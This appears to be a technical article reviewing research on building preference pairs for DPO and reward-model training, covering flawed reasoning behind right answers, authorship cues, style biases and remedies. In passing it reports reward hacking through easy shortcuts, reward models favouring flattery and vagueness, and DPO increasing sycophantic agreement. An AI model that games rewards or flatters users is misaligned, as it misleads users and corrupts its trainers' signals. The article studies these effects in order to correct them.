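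| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | What the pair teaches about reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | Flawed, wrong answer | Prefer sound reasoning |
| Flawed, right answer | Sound until the last line, wrong answer | Prefer flawed reasoning |
| Sound, right answer | Sound until the last line, wrong answer | Little, apart from the last line |
| Flawed, right answer | Flawed, wrong answer | Little, unless one is less flawed |

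The harm from the second kind of pair depends on how common it is. Suppose 70% of right solutions are sound, and 20% of wrong ones are sound until the last line. If a developer pairs right and wrong solutions at random, only the preferred solution has sound reasoning in 56% of pairs (0.7 × 0.8), and only the rejected one does in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). In the three-feature reward model described earlier, the first update to the weight on soundness is 0.5 × (0.56 − 0.06) = 0.25. If only 30% of right solutions are sound, the shares are 24% and 14%, and the update shrinks to 0.05. Labelling by final answer still favours sound reasoning as long as right solutions are sound more often than wrong ones, but the signal can be very weak.

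### How often right answers rest on bad reasoning

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with right answers for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. On harder benchmarks, a larger share of these solutions were flawed. The worst figures come from *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), which examined models from early 2025 on olympiad problems. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), only 12.5% of o1's solutions with the right final answer and 14.3% of o3-mini's were fully correct, and none from three other models were.

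Newer models do better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. That rate is uncertain because an author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. Physicists and a separate panel of AI reviewers agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one only about half the time.

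In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in models' solutions, such as guessing a formula or searching for a number that fits. Across eleven models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers to hard problems came from shortcuts. Among all solutions, right or wrong, 2.2% used shortcuts on easy problems and 37.4% did on the hardest set.

Some shortcuts are sound reasoning, though. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given product. The model estimates their size, tests nearby numbers and multiplies candidates until the product matches. They count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the primes are correct.

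Ren and colleagues also call their figures lower bounds, because their panel of AI judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. But the panel also flagged shortcuts in 17% of the solutions that experts had passed. With those error rates, the panel undercounts shortcuts only if their true share is above about 30%. It reported a share below that for ten of the eleven models, so those ten figures would be overestimates.

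*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most wrong steps in reasoning models' output don't affect the final answer, usually because the model backtracks. A judge that calls a solution flawed if it contains any false statement will therefore flag more solutions than one that checks only the steps the answer depends on.

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, cut off the last 10% of the reasoning in each solution and had the model finish it again several times, which avoided judging the reasoning itself. For short, correct solutions to hard problems, only about 74% of the new endings were correct. Many wrong solutions led to correct answers when the model finished them again.

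Some right answers may come from memory. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a sudden jump from confused working to the right result a "miracle step". They asked a small model for final answers without any working and looked at its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of flawed solution. This fits with recall, but the answers to the miracle-step problems may also be easier to guess.

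### Training on all four pairings

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the final answer matters for DPO in *Decomposing the Delta*. They sampled solutions to 3,500 maths problems from Nemotron-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. They then built four datasets from these solutions, one for each combination of right and wrong final answers in the chosen and rejected solutions, and trained the larger Nemotron-8B on each.

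| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Maths, average of seven benchmarks | Science, average of two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 71.1 | 56.65 |
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Right | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.63 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.09 |

All four datasets raised the maths average, even the one with reversed labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns partly from the final answer, but that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. They also note that models trained on the two datasets with wrong rejected answers scored slightly higher on science, and suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers to new subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

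### Could the differences be chance?

Lee and colleagues report one score for each dataset, without repeated runs, error bars or a control with random labels. The model samples its answers at random, so its score changes from one test to the next. If the seven maths benchmarks have their usual sizes, this gives the average score a standard deviation of at most about 0.7 points. Four equally good models would then typically differ by 1.5 points from best to worst, or by about 0.7 if the standard deviation were half as large. The observed spread was 1.1 points, so chance could explain most or all of it, even before counting the variation between training runs.

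The evidence for the science pattern is even weaker. If the four datasets were equally good, the two with wrong rejected answers would take the top two places by chance one time in six. Lin and Han found that DPO on maths works mainly by lowering the rejected answer's score, which makes the pattern plausible. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters more.

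The gains over the untrained model may also be partly luck, because Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run and may have picked it by its test scores. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the best of three equally good checkpoints scores about 0.6 points above their average, and training on the wrong-over-wrong dataset produced a gain of only 0.8 points.

### Why reversed labels might help

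If the gains are real, the reversed dataset's result is hard to explain. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers exactly reverses the first DPO step. Later steps should be roughly opposite too if the policy stays close to its starting point, as the very low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ suggests it did. Right-over-wrong pairs raised the maths average by 1.9 points, so reversed pairs should have lowered it by about as much, but they raised it by at least 0.8 points.

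If both datasets contained the same solutions, we can split the 1.9-point gain into a part that depends on the labels and a part that doesn't. The part that depends on the labels is half the difference between the two gains, which is at most (1.9 − 0.8)/2 = 0.55 points. The other part is at least 1.35 points.

This is also a problem for Lee and colleagues' explanation. Reversing a pair reverses the gap in reasoning quality along with the gap in correctness, so better reasoning could explain the gain from reversed pairs only if the wrong solutions were, on average, better reasoned than the right ones, which is unlikely.

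The wrong-over-wrong gain is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues don't say how they picked the winner when both answers were wrong. If they favoured better solutions, the model may have learned to prefer the less wrong answer, as in Yao's experiments. If they picked at random, the preferred answers were no better reasoned on average than the rejected ones, and the gain must come from something else.

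Reinforcement learning offers some candidates, since random rewards can improve scores there. Rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to Qwen having memorised benchmark problems. On a new, clean benchmark, only correct rewards helped consistently.
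- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's outputs, which is how widely it spreads its probability. A model that concentrates on its likeliest answers can score higher without learning anything new.
- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out, such as working through a problem in steps.

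DPO might produce similar effects, but Lee's experiment doesn't test for them. A useful control would be to train several models on the right-and-wrong pairs with the winners picked by coin toss. If these models also scored between 71.9 and 73.0, the labels would have contributed little. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used this kind of control, with ten random reassignments of the preference weights for each combination of model and dataset. The real weights increased the preference margin more than any of the forty reassignments did.

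### Selecting pairs by the quality of their reasoning

Lee and colleagues also tested reasoning quality more directly, with a different set of 16,500 pairs. The chosen solutions came from s1-32B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, a much weaker model from the same family. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the researchers averaged five ratings of each.

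| Quality | What the judge looks for | Average lead of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Step coherence | Each step follows from the one before | 2.00 |
| Strategy coherence | The overall plan suits the problem | 1.76 |
| Factuality | The solution respects the values and conditions given | 1.71 |
| Computational precision | No slips in arithmetic, signs or algebra | 1.67 |
| Signal-to-noise | Little repetition or digression | 1.21 |

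For each quality, the researchers trained Nemotron-8B on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in that quality. The best sets of 1,000 pairs raised scores by 2 points on the easier maths benchmarks, 2.3 on the harder ones and 0.8 on science. On the harder maths benchmarks, the model scored 56.4 before this training and 60 after training on the full dataset. Every selection of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of the full dataset's score. Selecting by step coherence gave the best or nearly the best results in most comparisons.

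Selecting for step coherence is sensible because the judge marks a solution down for unjustified leaps and unexplained numbers, which are typical of lucky answers. But the results don't show that it is better than selecting for the other qualities. At 1,000 pairs, the selections by step coherence and by strategy coherence shared 87.1% of their pairs, so any difference between those two runs came from the roughly 130 pairs they didn't share or from chance.

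The two answers in a selected pair may also differ in correctness. On the MATH benchmark, s1-32B scores 92.6 and s1-3B scores 61.0, so many of the pairs with the widest gaps probably contain one right answer and one wrong one. To separate the two effects, one would have to select by step coherence among pairs whose final answers are both right.

Lee and colleagues also did not train on 5,000 pairs picked at random. The full dataset may contain more pairs than the model needs, in which case any 5,000 would do. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection struggles to outperform random choice in online DPO, where the pairs come from the model as it trains. Lee and colleagues' result is good evidence that 5,000 pairs can be enough, but weaker evidence that a judge is needed to pick them.

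### Rejecting right answers with bad reasoning

A more direct approach is to allow a solution to be rejected even when its answer is right. If the chosen solution also has the right answer, the shared answer's effects on training mostly cancel, and the model learns from the difference in reasoning.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoME*, did this for a phone agent that reasons in stages: it summarises the screen, plans a subtask, decides on an action and writes the command. They score each of the first three stages by its information gain,

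log [p(right command | text up to this stage) / p(right command | text before this stage)],

with the probabilities coming from separately trained models. Suppose the right command has probability 0.4 after the screen summary. A plan that raises this to 0.6 has a gain of 0.41, and one that lowers it to 0.2 has a gain of −0.69. A chosen response must reach the right action with a positive gain at every stage. The rejected response either reaches the wrong action or reaches the right one through poor stages.

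The method, Info-DPO, scored 66.98% on the benchmark AITZ, compared with 65.37% for DPO with labels based on the action alone. On a second benchmark, AMEX, it scored 72.61% against 70.20%. Without the pairs in which both responses were right, the AITZ score was 65.93%, so those pairs seem to account for most of the gain there. However, a lucky guess in the plan would also raise information gain, which measures whether a stage makes the right command easier to predict.

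Mang and colleagues check the argument itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of criteria for each problem, such as proving a general claim instead of testing a few cases, and a smaller model uses the list to score solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, but a developer could use them to rank two solutions that both reach the right answer. Training with these rewards reduced the number of miracle steps to 50, from 175 when only the final answer was rewarded. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to the model writing out more of its working.

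Qian and colleagues turned their test of restarted solutions into a reward. For each attempt, the model writes eight new endings, and the share that are right replaces the original reward. An answer that was right by luck, with only two right endings out of eight, earns 0.25 instead of 1. If a wrong attempt earns an above-average reward, one of its right endings replaces the original ending, so training reinforces the good reasoning without the wrong ending.

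This raised Nemotron-3-Nano's score on the 2026 AIME competition to 95.4%, compared with 91.5% for ordinary GRPO. The difference is about one problem out of 30, and a Qwen model gained only one point over GRPO. The method can catch unstable guesses, but it may miss memorised answers, since the model can reproduce them after a restart.

Rejecting every solution with flawed reasoning from the start may slow learning. *FAPO* (2025) reports that a judge model found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the solutions from various models that reached the right answer. These solutions helped early in training, when the model could rarely produce a fully sound one, but later held it back by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. This suggests that, in a preference pair, such a solution could be useful as the chosen answer while the model is weak and as the rejected answer once the model can produce something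 better.

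## When the two answers come from different models

Some developers skip even the simple step of comparing final answers with a reference, and instead label answers by which model wrote them. A strong model writes every chosen answer, and a weaker one, often the model being trained, writes every rejected answer. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Intel dataset in which GPT-4's answers are chosen over those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The chosen answers in such a dataset are usually better, but every other consistent difference between the two models' writing also matches the label. A model can therefore widen the margin on every pair just by learning to recognise which model wrote each answer.

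### Seven ways to build a pair

Wang and colleagues tested how this affects safety. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and trained them with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 prompts in SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and trained each model on each set with DPO.

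For the safety test, every trained model received 100 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the six models; lower is better.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one people preferred in SafeRLHF | The trained model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
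| A larger model's | The trained model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from a pool of six small models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
| The one people preferred in SafeRLHF | The one people rejected in SafeRLHF | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from a pool of eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the trained model's own | Worst of the trained model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

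A reward model picked the best and worst answers. For all six models, the rate was lowest when the model being trained wrote both answers in each pair, and the pattern was similar with prompts from a second safety dataset.

The teacher's strength doesn't seem to be the problem, although Wang and colleagues emphasise that strong teachers did badly. The SafeRLHF answers did about as badly as GPT-4o's, and they come from models based on Alpaca, some of them no larger than the trained models. The same SafeRLHF chosen answers gave a rate of 26% when the rejected answers also came from SafeRLHF.

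A cruder measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, gives a different ranking. On that measure the pool of eleven models did best, with a 36% attack success rate, and the self-generated pairs averaged 54%. A model can refuse without using a stock phrase, so GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide.

The choice of pairs changed each model's average over five general benchmarks by at most 2 points, but some individual scores changed more. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 47 with the original dataset, but it gained 11 points on TruthfulQA. These runs used prompts from UltraFeedback, not SafeRLHF, so they don't show that the unsafe models kept their general abilities.

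### How an easy cue can stop the learning

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the model being trained wrote both answers, the loss stayed fairly high and fell slowly. Wang and colleagues interpret the sudden drop as reward hacking, meaning that the model reached a low loss through a shortcut, without learning what it was supposed to learn from the pairs.

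The DPO weight σ(−m) explains why a shortcut would block other learning. At a loss of 0.01, σ(−m) is also about 0.01, so the pair has almost no further effect. In an invented example, the two answers in every pair differ by 4 in traits that reveal the author and by 1 in safety. As in the three-feature reward model, all feature weights start at zero and the step size is 1. The first step raises the authorship weight to 2 and the safety weight to 0.5. The margin is then 4 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 8.5, which reduces σ(−m) from 0.5 to 0.0002, and training practically stops. If the answers differed only in safety, the safety weight would reach 2.3 after ten steps.

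Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On the pairs with GPT-4o's answers, it scored nearly all chosen answers close to 1 and nearly all rejected answers close to 0. On self-generated pairs, the scores overlapped. Across models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier separated the answers moderately well. It was higher when the classifier separated them very well and also when it separated them very poorly, perhaps because the answers in pairs that are hard to separate differ little in safety.

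### What would show that authorship is to blame

Easy separation doesn't prove that the classifier, or the model trained with DPO, used differences between the two source models. If every chosen answer were a refusal and every rejected answer were harmful, a classifier could separate them just as easily and the DPO loss would also fall fast, but the easy cue would be the one the model should learn.

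The three worst of the seven designs also never compared the two answers, so some rejected answers may have been safer than the chosen ones. It is fairer to compare only the designs that used a reward model. Among those, taking answers from a single model instead of a pool of models lowered attack success from 22% or 28% to 14%. That is a sizeable effect, but much smaller than the gap between 14% and the 54–57% of the worst designs.

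Likelihood displacement is another possible explanation. After SFT on safety examples, the trained model presumably refused some prompts. When GPT-4o refused the same prompt, DPO made the model's own wording of the refusal less likely. Razin's experiments showed that training on pairs in which both answers are refusals can make a model refuse less often in general.

Self-generated pairs made models less safe in Razin's experiments and not in Wang's, but most of Razin's pairs contained two refusals. Wang's pairs probably included more with one safe and one unsafe answer, because the models had received only SFT and the reward model picked the best and worst of several samples.

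Wang and colleagues tried removing three possible cues from pairs that combined SafeRLHF's preferred answers with the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% before any change, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant. With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

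Removing a few surface cues is unlikely to hide which model wrote an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%, falling to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph and 91.4% when they had to use plain text. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model reworded the texts. But the classifier did little better than chance at telling apart answers that one model produced with different sampling settings, which fits the idea that a pair contains almost no authorship cue when the same model wrote both answers.

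A proper control would vary authorship while keeping safety fixed. For each prompt, the researchers would collect a safe and an unsafe answer from each of two authors, and the safe answer would always be the chosen one. One author would write all the chosen answers in an aligned dataset, while each would write half of them in a balanced dataset. If the difference in authorship causes the harm, training on the balanced dataset should produce a much safer model. Training on a second aligned dataset with the authors swapped would check whether one author's answers are simply better to train on.

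Another test would take less compute because it requires no new training. Researchers could take a model already trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers and give it pairs in which GPT-4o's answer is the unsafe one. If the model still scores that answer higher, it has learned to score answers by which model wrote them.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a way to weaken the cue by having a stronger model edit the rejected answer as little as possible to produce the chosen one, instead of writing a new answer. This raised the word overlap between the two answers from 24% to 43%. Some of the cue remains, because the stronger model's wording appears only in the chosen answer.

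### Solving a pair without the image

Researchers can test for shortcuts more directly in models that answer questions about images, because they can remove the image that should decide the label. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 image-and-text pairs, then repeated the training without the images. The model trained without images did as well as the first, or slightly better, on a test of hallucination, which means describing things that aren't in the picture.

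Reward models can learn the same shortcut. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets, with and without the images. The table shows how often each model picked the chosen answer on new pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

| Dataset | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
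| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

POVID makes its rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones. The insertions tend to be descriptions that the question didn't ask for, so a reward model can spot them without seeing the picture. Models trained with images had an average accuracy of 91.4%, which fell to 68.1% when Li and colleagues tested them on the other datasets. These models were also, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. This is good evidence that they relied on the text even though they had the images.

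In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) found that removing a helpful caption barely changed the margins of models trained with DPO. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, since the models still had the image the caption described.

One remedy is to keep the answer fixed and change the image. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, did this with microscope slides of tumours. Each pair consists of one question and two real slides, x_A and x_B, from different patients with the same type of cancer, and the correct answers, y_A and y_B, are opposites. With s for the DPO score, the loss is

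L = −½ log σ(s(x_A, y_A) − s(x_B, y_A)) − ½ log σ(s(x_B, y_B) − s(x_A, y_B)).

Each bracket contains the same answer twice, so any part of the score that depends only on the text cancels. The model can lower the loss only by using a difference between the slides. After this training, when the model gave two slides different answers, it matched them to the right slides 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a control without such pairs and 50% expected by chance. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

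Removing part of a slide to create the second image didn't work as well. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed from one slide to the other. Training only on pairs of real slides raised this measure from 0.072 to 0.190, while training only on pairs with an edited slide lowered it to 0.067. The model could apparently detect the editing itself, as the reward models detected POVID's inserted details.

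### Adding reversed pairs

In ordinary text data, the prompt corresponds to the image. Both answers in a pair usually address the prompt, so a reward model may be able to rank them without using it. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added pairs in which the chosen answer was written for the prompt and the rejected answer was written for a different one. Even an answer rejected in its original pair is chosen over an off-topic one. This raised the reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%.

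Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, reverse the preference without making either answer off topic. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes a good answer with three. The usual pair rejects this answer in favour of a corrected one. The reversed pair contains the same two answers, but its prompt asks for three bullet points, so the original answer is chosen. Each answer is therefore better for one prompt and worse for the other.

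The researchers built the pairs for Qwen3-4B as follows:

1. The model answers prompts with requirements that a program can check, and the researchers keep answers that meet some but not all of them.
2. A teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives a hint, and Qwen3-4B corrects its own answer. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs.
3. If the failed answer is truthful, safe and complete, the teacher writes a new prompt that it satisfies.
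4. The teacher checks that the preference really reverses under the new prompt. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

After DPO on the ordinary pairs alone, the model scored the originally failed answer higher under its new prompt in only 6.8% of 146 held-out cases. Adding the reversed pairs raised this to 62.3%, and the model still ranked the answers correctly under the original prompts. Duplicating 282 ordinary pairs instead had no effect. Mechanically changing the violated requirements in the original prompt, without describing what the answer achieved, gave 32.9%.

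The average margin under the new prompts was only just above zero, so the model learned the reversal weakly. These margins measure changes since training began, so a wrong sign doesn't mean that the model would write the wrong answer. Still, the reversed pairs improved behaviour. In the third turn of multilingual conversations, the model scored 69.45 for following instructions before training, 66.14 after training on ordinary pairs and 70.48 with the reversed pairs added. On the instruction benchmark IFEval, the gain over ordinary pairs was 2.9 points in the main run but only about 1 point on average over three other runs.

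Qwen3-4B wrote both answers, so this experiment doesn't test authorship. If a strong model had written the corrections, reversed pairs would sometimes put the weaker model's answer on the chosen side, which should make authorship a weaker cue. The method is less suited to safety data, because a developer wouldn't want to prefer a harmful answer for any prompt, and the filter excludes unsafe answers. But a refusal can go on either side, since it is right for a harmful request and wrong for a harmless one.

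### Why pairs from two models can still help

The safety results seem to contradict Geng's finding that pairs from two weak models can improve a stronger one. *Olmo 3* also reports that a large difference in quality between the answers was critical for gains from DPO. Pairs from two fixed models and pairs labelled by a GPT judge improved different benchmarks, so the developers combined them.

Learning to recognise which model wrote an answer may be useful when that model's habits include the skill the developer wants. A stronger model tends to check its work and give more detail, and a student that moves toward those habits may solve more problems without judging any pair on its content. Safety training has to teach the student to change its reply according to what the user asks, and a general shift toward another model's style doesn't teach that. The rejected answers also differ, since Geng's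 came from another model, while Wang's worst designs pushed the student away from its own answers, possibly including its refusals. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

The general gains are not guaranteed either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports ten runs with chosen answers from Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. The average benchmark score changed by −1.0% to +1.6%, and by less than half a percent in six of the runs.

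Pairs from two models can also teach habits that these benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model through its training. DPO more than doubled how often the model gave in and agreed with users, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo the change. Training only on the pairs in which one model always wrote the chosen answer and another always wrote the rejected one produced more of this behaviour than training only on the pairs labelled by the GPT judge.

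## When a reward model learns style in place of correctness

In DPO, a cue such as authorship changes the policy directly, but a separate reward model first makes the cue part of a score, which developers then apply to answers unlike any in the training data. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 points for every extra 100 words. If the two answers in most training pairs differ in length by about 100 words, correctness usually decides the ranking and the reward model looks accurate. But a policy trained against this score can gain 2.5 points by adding 500 words to a wrong answer, more than the 2 points it would gain by getting the answer right.

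Rewards that don't come from preference pairs can have the same weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward that depends mainly on how many of an answer's claims are supported. True claims that are irrelevant to the question raise the reward as much as relevant ones.

### Why short or plain rejected answers teach style

In open preference datasets, the chosen answer is the longer one 56–63% of the time, according to earlier work cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Although this imbalance is mild, reward models trained on such data give scores that correlate strongly with length.

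The three-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose the rejected answer is shorter in 60% of pairs and longer in 40%. In 20% of pairs, only the rejected answer is wrong, and in the rest the two answers are equally correct. Both weights start at zero. The first update adds 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 to the weight on length and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the weight on correctness, so the two features now have equal weight.

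More training would fix this if the network could detect both features equally well. The weight on correctness would keep growing, because correctness never favors the rejected answer, while the weight on length would level off at about 0.4. But length is much easier to detect. If the network represents correctness a tenth as strongly as length, the first update to the weight on correctness is a tenth as large, and that weight then multiplies a feature a tenth the size. After one step, a longer answer scores 0.1 higher and a correct one only 0.001 higher. Developers often train reward models for a single pass over the data, so correctness may never affect the score as much as length does.

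The same applies to layout and agreeableness if the rejected answers are plain or blunt more often than they are wrong. Swapped labels can increase the length bias further (see the next section).

### Easy and hard negatives in contrastive learning

Rejected answers that match the chosen ones in style should force a model to learn something else. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on images. A network learned to tell a matching image from non-matching ones, called negatives, which play the role of rejected answers. Each image had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures.

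When the negatives were easy to tell apart from the match, the network represented colour well but shape and texture badly. When the researchers made the task harder by choosing negatives that the network represented as similar to the match, shape and texture improved but colour got worse. Across 33 networks, those with a lower training loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, so a low loss did not show that a network had learned all the useful features.

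Robinson and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised case with unlimited negatives, a network that minimises the loss discards any feature that the matches and the negatives always share. This doesn't fully carry over to reward models, where a shared feature keeps its weight. For example, a reward model that already favours long answers can keep doing so after training on pairs of equal length. Correcting the bias requires pairs in which the longer answer is the rejected one.

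### Measuring five surface traits

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, by which they mean touching on many points without giving details on any. These traits tend to occur together in ordinary answers, so the researchers built counterfactual pairs, whose two answers differ mainly in one trait:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
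2. It rewrites the answer to add the trait, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else.
3. It rewrites the result to remove the trait again.

The test compares the answers from steps 2 and 3, which are both rewrites and so share most of the habits that rewriting introduces. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared their majority vote with the choices of four reward models. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

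| Trait | How often reward models favoured the answer with the trait | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists | 89.5% | about as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | somewhat less often than people | about 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% for lists.

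The human votes are noisy, though. The published agreement rates imply that, leaving out ties and split votes, all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs. Much of the disagreement between humans and reward models on those traits may therefore come from noise in the votes. The votes on vagueness were unanimous 57% of the time, but the judges were three of the paper's authors. Jargon may be the most convincing case, because outside judges voted and the gap between them and the reward models was large.

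When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models favoured the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time. If such models label preference data, their bias towards flattery can affect the labels and new reward models trained on those labels.

### How far the training data explain the bias

To look for the source of the bias, the team examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

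These figures explain the direction of the bias better than its size. The labels favor lists most strongly, but people like lists too. The labels favor jargon only slightly, yet reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. Across the five traits, the correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

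Part of the apparent exaggeration arises because the test records only which answer scores higher, not by how much. A Bradley-Terry model that learned the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would score an answer with jargon 0.18 points higher than an otherwise equal answer without it. It would therefore rank the answer with jargon first every time, and the test would record a preference of 100%.

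The Skywork data are also unlikely to be the only source of these biases, since the three commercial judges share several of them. A direct test would be to train new reward models on data in which the traits are balanced, but Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the existing ones instead.

### Adding the trait to the rejected answer

The researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, then had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer unchanged. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per trait lowered the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured a trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

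| Trait | Change in disagreement with people, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the models' preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. The same training lowered the average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by about 0.9%.

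These training pairs isolate a trait less cleanly than the test pairs do. The chosen answer was already better before GPT-4o changed the rejected one, so the two answers differ in both quality and the trait. Training then penalises the trait in every pair, and none of the new pairs includes a good answer that has it.

Adding pairs with the trait in the rejected answer can easily overcorrect the bias. Of 1,000 Skywork pairs in which only one answer uses a list, about 655 would have the list in the chosen answer and 345 in the rejected answer. Adding 310 pairs with the list in the rejected answer would even the numbers. The researchers used 750 such pairs, and they fine-tuned without the original pairs that would have counteracted them. A safer design might add the trait to the chosen answer in some pairs and to the rejected answer in an equal number of others, so that it no longer predicts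 the label.

### A benchmark with matched styles

RewardBench is a poor test of style bias because some of its labels may reflect style. For many of its chat questions, the answer labeled as better is the one from the model with the higher win rate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found labels that look wrong as a result. In one case, the prompt asks for corrections to a transcript, and the answer marked as better is a wordy explanation that introduces new errors.

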